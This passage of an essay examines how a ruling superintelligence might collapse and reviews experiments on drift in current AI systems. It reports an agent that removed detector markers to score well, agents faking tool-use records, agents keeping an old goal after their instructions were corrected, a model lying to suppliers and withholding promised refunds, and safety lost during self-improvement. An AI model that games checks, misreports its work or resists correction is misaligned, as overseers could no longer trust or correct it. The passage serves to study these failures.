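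An AI ruler could station loyal forces in every settlement to act without waiting for orders, but forces with that much independence could also rebel. The AI could avoid this problem by staying on Earth, where light takes less than a tenth of a second to travel halfway around the planet. It would then give up most of what space offers, and it would still have to stop anyone else from leaving.

### Whether any mind can be fully unified

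Wolf Tivy argues in Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* that internal conflict would eventually destroy any singleton. He claims that minds and governments are only ever partly unified, and only while their parts work together against outside resistance. Without that resistance, they fall back into internal disagreement.

Tivy thinks a ruler can't avoid creating factions. It would need specialized parts, and it would sometimes have to try out competing plans in the real world because it couldn't predict which would work best. For example, it might not know whether to base its economy on conventional industry or on machines that copy themselves. It would have to build some of each, and the two would compete for space and resources.

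According to Tivy, such factions would conflict even if they agreed on ultimate values, because each would have its own practical interests. With no foreign enemy to unite them, each would seek independence from the others. The resulting wars would destroy any values that didn't help a faction survive. A dictator who tried to manage the factions would either lose touch with the system or internalize so many of its conflicts that he too became incoherent.

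The argument fits human organizations well. The people who run an intelligence agency and an army may all want to defend their country, but they also want promotions, budgets and prestige. An AI's sub-agents need not want any of these. If an AI's food and flood departments both cared only about the total welfare of the population, the food department would give up land whenever flood defenses would do more good there. The departments might disagree about the facts, but they would have no reason to hide evidence from each other.

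The AI's makers would have to give its parts a goal they all share. Two identical copies that each want "my own survival" have different goals, because "my own" means something different for each copy, whereas two copies that want people to be healthy have the same goal. An AI might also reward each department for its own measured results, because these are easier to check than the department's contribution to total welfare. That would recreate the kind of conflict Tivy describes.

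The parts could also inspect one another. Turchin and Denkenberger report a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied the mathematics of AI goals, in which separate AIs show each other their source code and agree on a joint goal. They object that an AI could show fake code. This is a serious problem between separate rival AIs, but less so within one system, where the AI controls the hardware and can check which program is running. Even real code might not reveal what a complicated program would do.

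Tivy rejects the proposal because he thinks mathematics limits how well any system can predict its own behavior. He cites several theorems, including Löb's, and says MIRI looked for designs that would overcome these limits and gave up. But the theorems don't rule out cooperation between programs. In a 2014 paper that Turchin and Denkenberger cite, Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues use Löb's theorem to show how two programs that can read each other's code could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

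MIRI's failure shows that unity is hard to guarantee, but an AI could stay unified without a guarantee. Tivy's evidence also comes from minds and societies whose parts never had identical goals or the ability to read one another's thoughts. It gives good reason to expect disagreement inside a ruling AI, but not to conclude that it must end in war.

### Bugs and failed restarts

An AI that avoided civil war could still halt because of an ordinary bug. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that testing becomes harder as a system grows, because the number of states it can be in grows much faster than its size. A machine with 10 on–off switches has 1,024 possible states, and one with 300 has more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could test them all, and some bugs appear only when several working parts interact in an unusual way.

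The first programmers could have left a "sleeping" bug that has no effect until the AI is much larger or meets a rare situation. The hardware could also introduce a fault, for example if a radioactive atom decayed and flipped one bit in the description of the AI's goals. Redundant copies would protect against the hardware fault, but not against a bug present in every copy.

An AI that has to stop its current version before starting a new one also risks losing control of its surroundings in between, and the new version may not start. It could avoid the gap by running both versions together and transferring its work gradually, but having two powerful versions running at once is how Turchin and Denkenberger's fork begins.

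Turchin and Denkenberger hope that a superhuman AI could recover from most bugs, perhaps by switching to a "safe mode" that runs only its most basic functions. They add that a decentralized design like the internet's might survive bugs better but be more prone to wars between its parts. They also expect competition to push AIs toward riskier changes, so a ruler with no competitors could at least take its time over testing.

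### What Turing's theorem leaves open

Turchin and Denkenberger also cite Alan Turing's halting problem, writing that any AI is a computer program and that nobody, including the AI itself, can predict whether or when it will halt. Turing's theorem doesn't support a claim this broad, because it shows only that no single method can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

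The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a program H could always give the right answer. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D itself, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H is wrong about D in both cases, so no such program can exist.

People can still verify many individual programs. A program that counts down from ten to zero, for example, provably stops. Engineers can make a program easier to verify by limiting how many times each step may repeat. A ruling AI could also set a time limit on every calculation and switch to a simpler method if the answer took too long, without needing to predict whether the calculation would halt.

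Proving that an AI will never halt would not prove that it will govern well. A program stuck in an endless loop never halts in Turing's sense, but the people who depend on it would see no difference between it and a program that had halted. An AI could also keep running perfectly while giving bad orders.

### Philosophical landmines

Turchin and Denkenberger use the term "philosophical landmines" for ideas that could make an AI halt, enter an endless loop or become dangerous. For instance, an AI might realize that it can't prove any goal from facts about the world, conclude that its own goals are arbitrary, and stop pursuing them. They think this is especially likely if an AI can modify its goals, as it could under coherent extrapolated volition. Other landmines include a contradiction in the AI's goals, the suspicion that it lives in a simulation, and doubt about whether it exists.

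The discovery that goals can't be proved would stop an AI only if its design required it to justify a goal before acting on it. A chess program, for example, chooses moves without proving that winning is worthwhile. Most people who encounter these ideas also go on with their lives. The danger of halting is therefore greatest for an AI that follows explicit arguments to any conclusion and has no habits or default rules to fall back on.

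The mathematics of infinity could leave an AI unable to choose between actions. If the universe already contains infinite value, adding a finite amount leaves the total infinite. An AI that ranked actions by total value would therefore rank feeding a city and letting it starve equally. It could avoid this by comparing only the differences its actions make, but that rule can also fail if an action might have infinite effects. As a precaution, a designer could tell the AI to keep essential services running whenever its calculations gave no clear answer.

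### The claim that self-prediction causes collapse

In April 2025, a writer using the name KaedeHamasaki proposed a more general reason for an AI to fail from within, called the "Structural Singularity" (KaedeHamasaki 2025, *KaedeHamasaki's Quick takes*). Under this hypothesis, an AI that improves itself by predicting its own behavior could collapse even if its goals are not wrong. *When Self-Optimizing AI Collapses From Within* describes how the AI's predictions begin to target its own internal design, each round of optimization intensifies the next, and the system eventually collapses from overload.

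These steps describe a possible sequence of events, but they don't show that one leads to the next. *The Structural Singularity of Self-Optimizing AI* says collapse comes when the "recursive load" exceeds the system's "stabilizing capacity". The posts don't define either quantity in a measurable way, and they offer no equation or experiment to show that the load must grow faster than the capacity.

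Suppose an AI spends 10% of its computing power on predicting itself, a tenth of that on predicting its own predictions, and so on. Even an endless series of predictions would use only about 11% of its power (0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + …). If each level used as much power as the one before, the total would grow without limit, but the AI could stop after two or three levels. A derivation of the hypothesis would therefore have to show why an AI would need to continue past the point where further predictions were useful.

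*The Structural Singularity of Self-Optimizing AI* recommends limiting the recursion to prevent a collapse. If an AI can limit it without losing much ability, the failure is a design mistake that a competent system could avoid. The hypothesis is also difficult to test because almost any behavior could fit it. KaedeHamasaki suggests that a collapse might look like silence or stagnation, or that people might even mistake it for success.

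KaedeHamasaki presents the idea as an open hypothesis, without a proof, and asks for counterexamples. The hypothesis gives little reason to expect a ruling AI to collapse. By contrast, *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formal argument for a narrower claim, that models degenerate if they learn only from their own output.

### What a collapse would do to people

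Human states have often ended without ruining the people they ruled. Curry reports that some collapses left most people better off, because many premodern states were predatory and extremely unequal. Farmers could keep growing food after the tax collectors disappeared. But people who had lived under a ruling AI for centuries might not know how to operate the systems that fed them, and some of those systems might be too complicated for anyone but the AI to run.

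The loss people suffer if the AI's rule collapses, *L*, would depend heavily on how quickly the AI failed. Suppose people can learn to take over 1% of its functions each month. If it stops all at once, they need 100 months to replace it, and the services lost in the meantime equal 50 months of total outage. If it loses 2% of its functions each month, the loss is half as large. If it loses only 1% a month, people can keep up and lose nothing.

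The real difference could be even larger, because people can't wait months for food or water. Sudden failure also gives nobody time to decide what to save first. Turchin and Denkenberger warn that military drones left without central supervision might start wars, which could destroy the equipment people would need for recovery. An AI that failed gradually could still disarm its robots and publish instructions for running the power grid.

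A gradual failure would not help people if the AI lost its ability to govern before its ability to hold power. It might distribute food badly while still preventing anyone else from setting up a better system. People would be safer if the AI first lost its power to suppress alternatives, while farms and hospitals still ran.

Designers could make this more likely by letting local systems work on their own. A commenter on Hanson's post argues that centralized systems fail all at once when they control their parts too tightly, whereas independent parts can take over from those that fail. For example, each region could keep a few months of food and a simple power system that people knew how to operate. The AI could also hold regular drills in which it switched itself off in one region for a week. A ruler determined to keep absolute control might refuse, because people who could live without it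 could also resist it more easily.

Turchin and Denkenberger themselves think a late halt is improbable, though they don't give a figure. They expect the danger from AI to peak between the first self-improving system and the time one AI or a group of AIs gains global power, and to decline after that. Their view is plausible for any one year, since an established ruler would be good at finding faults and under no pressure to take risks. But over a million years, even a constant risk of 1 in 100,000 a year would make a halt almost certain.

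## What experiments on current AI systems show about drift and collapse

Nobody can measure how likely a superintelligence is to fail in a given year, but researchers can let today's AI systems learn from their own output, rewrite their own code or run a simulated business for months, and record what goes wrong. Most of these systems are language models, which learn from text, or agents, which combine a language model with a goal and tools for acting on a computer.

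### Learning from one's own output

A ruling AI that had read everything people wrote might train its successors on text it produced. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tried this on a small scale in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They trained a language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated this. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church-building with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. The researchers called this degradation "model collapse".

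A simpler case shows why collapse happens. Suppose someone fits a bell curve to some data, draws samples from the curve, fits a new curve to those samples, and repeats this many times. Shumailov and colleagues showed that the curve's spread eventually falls to zero, as *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) recounts. With 100 samples per round, the standard variance estimate is on average 1% too low, because it measures distances from the samples' own average instead of the true one. On average, the variance falls to 37% of its original value after 100 rounds (0.99¹⁰⁰) and to less than 1% after 500. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes collapse mainly to this gradual loss of information about the real data.

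When an AI model is trained on its own output, it loses rare cases first. If a ruling AI learned what people want from its own earlier descriptions of them, it might lose information about unusual ways of life long before it lost basic facts, such as that people need food.

In the experiment's basic version, each generation's text replaced the data before it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that collapse does not occur if developers keep the original data and add the new text to it. In a simple statistical model they analyzed, each round of replacement adds the same amount of error, so 100 rounds produce 100 times as much error as one. If the data accumulates, round *i* adds only 1/*i*² as much error as the first, and the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first round's error.

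Later work is less reassuring. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that a model trained on accumulated data still performs worse than one trained only on real data. The review *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that even a small proportion of AI-generated data can cause collapse, and cites a proof that stability requires a high enough ratio of real data. Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that researchers use the term in different senses, so some might count a loss of quality that stops growing as collapse and others might not.

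Accumulation also dilutes the original data. If each generation adds as much text as people originally wrote, human writing makes up 10% of the total after nine rounds and 1% after 99. A ruling AI could protect the original files with digital error correction and give them extra weight in training. Learning about people born later would be harder. If they grew up reading what the AI wrote, their writing would partly repeat it, so new human data would contain less independent information.

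These results mostly concern models that learn to imitate. Most self-improving agents instead learn by running programs and seeing whether they work, which gives them information they did not produce.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. It starts with one coding agent that runs on a fixed language model. The agent studies logs of its attempts, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to an archive if it can still edit code. It then picks an agent from the archive to rewrite next, favoring those with high scores and few descendants.

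After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gains carried over to a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the rewritten one 59.5%. These scores are no longer impressive, since newer models solve nearly all of SWE-bench, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). But they show that an agent can improve itself by rewriting its own code.

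When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive of earlier versions, so that the system always rewrote its latest one, a single bad change made later progress harder. In the successful run, which used the archive, performance dropped temporarily twice along the line of agents that led to the best one. A ruling AI could also keep its earlier versions and return to one after a bad rewrite, but it would first have to recognize that the rewrite was bad. In this experiment, the researchers chose the test used to identify bad rewrites.

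The researchers also gave the system a different task, which was to produce agents that didn't fake tool use. The language model sometimes wrote out a false record of using a tool, for example claiming that a program had passed tests the model had never run. The researchers' software inserted special markers whenever an agent really used a tool, and it detected fakes by looking for those markers in the model's own text.

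One agent got a perfect score of 2 after two rewrites. It had removed the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the detector had nothing to find. The best agent that didn't cheat scored 1.67. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and saw this kind of cheating more often when agents could see the code.

This is wireheading on a small scale, though the agent didn't have to want a high score for it to happen. The system kept whatever scored well, including a rewrite that broke the detector. The example is a single run with three test tasks. It doesn't contradict the theorem that a realistic agent keeps its goals, because no agent here used its own goals to judge its successor. But it shows how a system can go wrong if it approves its successors by their scores.

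The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its language model or the rule for choosing which agent to rewrite. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems with fewer limits, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, which can edit the procedure they use to improve themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform. A ruling AI might need a similar measure for its values, since a version that behaves well could still produce descendants that don't.

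### Safety lost during self-improvement

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured whether agents become more dangerous as they improve themselves, which scores on programming tasks don't show. They use "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise during self-improvement without anyone attacking the agent or deliberately training it on bad examples.

They first tested models that had trained themselves on tasks they made up, mostly in programming. All of them did worse on standard safety tests, such as tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. Safety declined gradually over a run of 200 training steps. It declined even when the training data contained nothing harmful, perhaps because nothing in the training rewarded the models for continuing to refuse. An extra round of safety training raised one model's safety score only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still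 below its score before the self-training.

An agent can also change without retraining. In one experiment, a coding agent wrote down strategies from its past work and consulted them later. In another, software redesigned the series of steps an agent followed. The table shows how each agent responded to requests for harmful code before these changes, after them, and after the researchers added a short warning to its instructions.

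| Agent and response | Before | After self-improvement | With a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a memory: refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Agent with a memory: fully complied | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Agent with redesigned steps: refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Agent with redesigned steps: fully complied | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The warnings helped, but neither agent returned to its earlier level of safety.

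Change could also be sudden. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for more than 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds bring good ratings, and its conduct collapsed by round 60. The conclusion was correct, but the agent mistakenly treated the ratings as the purpose of its job. A ruling AI that watched only for slow drift could miss a change like this.

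Some of the study's most alarming figures show that agents were unsafe, but not that they had become less safe. When agents built software tools and later reused them, 65.5% of cases were unsafe on average, and the best model refused only about 7% of outside projects that contained hidden malicious code. The study does not compare these results with those of an earlier, safer version of the agents. In the main test of misleading memories, the researchers also wrote the memories themselves. The study's before-and-after comparisons of the same system are better evidence of drift.

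### Flaws that pass from one model to another

If a ruling AI trained its own successor, a small fault in the training data could affect much more than the task it came from. Jan Betley and colleagues reported an example in 2025, which they called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples whose answers contained security holes the user hadn't asked for. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none.

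The effect disappeared when the examples made it clear that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would give such answers, as well as how to write bad code. The researchers chose the bad examples deliberately, and Shao and colleagues stress that their own study differs in this respect. But an AI that generated millions of examples for its successor could include such faults by accident.

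An AI that inspected the training data might still fail to prevent this. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a "student" model on the lists. The student named the owl as its favorite animal about 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Misaligned teachers passed on harmful tendencies in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The researchers called this effect subliminal learning.

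It worked only when teacher and student started from the same or a very similar underlying model. This is a problem for an AI that trains new versions of itself, because parent and successor would often be closely related. Such an AI could use training data from a system of a different design, but it would then have to trust that system's values, which might also be flawed.

### Keeping a goal over a long run

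Agents may also drift from their instructions as they work, without any change to the underlying model. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this in a simulated stock market. Each agent had to pursue one goal, such as maximizing profit, while news and messages pushed it toward a conflicting one, such as cutting emissions. All the agents tended to drift more when the task was long and the pressure strong, partly because they increasingly copied patterns in the record of the run as it grew.

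*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. It scored drift from 0 (all the money is in stocks that fit the goal) to 1 (all of it is in stocks that don't). GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted, but the newer ones, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, stayed at about 0 for all 30 steps.

The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, and showed them its record. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Versions that reason before answering did better, but some of them identified the correct goal and still failed to pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

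In a harder version, the agent had to cut emissions for 32 steps and then switch to maximizing profit. Most of the models that took over after the switch put new money into profitable stocks but never sold the stocks already in the portfolio. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps.

Some proposals would start a fresh copy of an AI's original mind whenever a hard question comes up, but that copy might absorb the errors of whoever briefed it. In these experiments, some new models with no history of drift drifted after reading the record of a model that had. The evidence is limited, because each stock-market test used only ten runs and one record from GPT-4o-mini. The effect also varied when the researchers moved from stocks to a simulated emergency room.

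An AI that resists drift by ignoring pressure to abandon its goal may also ignore a legitimate correction. In another test, the researchers changed an agent's official instructions halfway through, and Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal.

Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs published in 2025, tests much longer work. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for months, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a $2 daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the most money on average, but every model had runs that failed. In one, Claude treated the business as closed and tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. The failures didn't coincide with when a model's working memory filled up, so forgetting alone doesn't explain them.

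Later models were much steadier. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished a second version, which lasts a simulated year, with about $8,000 on average. Andon Labs reported that the model also lied to suppliers and promised customers refunds that it never sent. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximize its balance, so it kept to its goal well, but the goal did not mention honesty.

Teams of agents have further ways to fail. In 2025, Mert Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures of several such systems into 14 types, including withholding information, ignoring other agents and stopping before anyone had checked the work. Adding agents doesn't always make a system safer. The redesigned system in the table above wrote three answers to each request and chose one. Shao and colleagues found that it could favor a more detailed answer even when that answer was more harmful. In one case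 it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only simulated doing so. A step that picks one answer, unlike a majority vote, can therefore amplify the error of a single copy.

### How far AI systems now build their successors

These failures would matter more if AI systems designed the next generation without people. No company claims to have reached that point, but AI now does a large part of the work. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. A typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

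Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. In one test, the goal was to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

In a more open-ended project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the gap the agents closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

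Evidence about Claude's research judgment is more mixed. Anthropic asked various models what they would do next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. A separate Claude model judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other cases where the researcher's choice had been good, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

By August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work without human involvement in any area that Anthropic measured. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic based the figure on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. One Claude model studied how much AI contributed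 to each kind of task, and another assigned the ratings.

It is less clear how much faster research now moves. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August risk report, said AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast. METR then studied the company from August 12 to October 29. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers.

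Outsiders can't fully check even METR's figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, citing confidentiality. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, notes that evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

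### Whether small faults would compound

Anthropic says it is very uncertain what would happen to alignment if AI systems built their own successors. Those systems might be aligned enough to find solutions that people have missed, or wise enough to stop. Or today's rare cases of misalignment could compound from one generation to the next, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lost control. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely with aligned systems.

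The outcome depends on whether each generation adds more faults than it removes. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.01% of its actions. If that rate grows by half with each generation, it reaches about 33% after 20 generations (0.01% × 1.5²⁰). If it instead falls by a tenth with each generation, it drops to about 0.001% over the same period.

The experiments show faults both spreading and being corrected. Training on insecure code turned a narrow fault into a broad one, and subliminal learning passed faults from one model to another through data that looked harmless. But when GPT-5.1 took over from a drifting model, it corrected course. None of the studies followed a realistic line of AI models through many generations, so nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

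People can still step in, though they see little of what the agents do. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and passed about 50 of them to people. If the monitors came from the same line of models as the agents, they might share the agents' faults.

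### What carries over to a superintelligence

A more capable AI would probably avoid some of these failures. Newer models kept to their goal under pressure that had made GPT-4o-mini drift from its goal. When Shao and colleagues told agents to check outside projects for danger, Qwen3-235B refused 69% of the malicious ones, up from about 7% without that instruction. A superintelligence would be unlikely to mistake a daily fee for a crime, and it might not need to be told to check for danger.

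Intelligence helps less with model collapse, because reasoning cannot recover information that is completely lost. To avoid collapse, a superintelligence would have to keep its original data and continue observing the world. Systems that pursue a score could even cheat more as they become more capable, because they can find more ways to raise the score.

The largest difference is that the arguments for stability assume an AI that can either predict how a rewrite would change its behavior or reliably compare itself with a preserved original. The systems in these experiments could do neither. The Darwin Gödel Machine could identify a bad rewrite only by testing it, and the self-trained models had no way to notice that they had become less safe. Their failures are therefore weak evidence of how stable an AI with such self-knowledge would be.

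These experiments show that a learned system can lose good behavior without anyone intending it, even while it gets better at its job. Self-knowledge would protect a ruling AI's values only once the AI had acquired it. If its values had already drifted by then, the AI would preserve the drifted ones.
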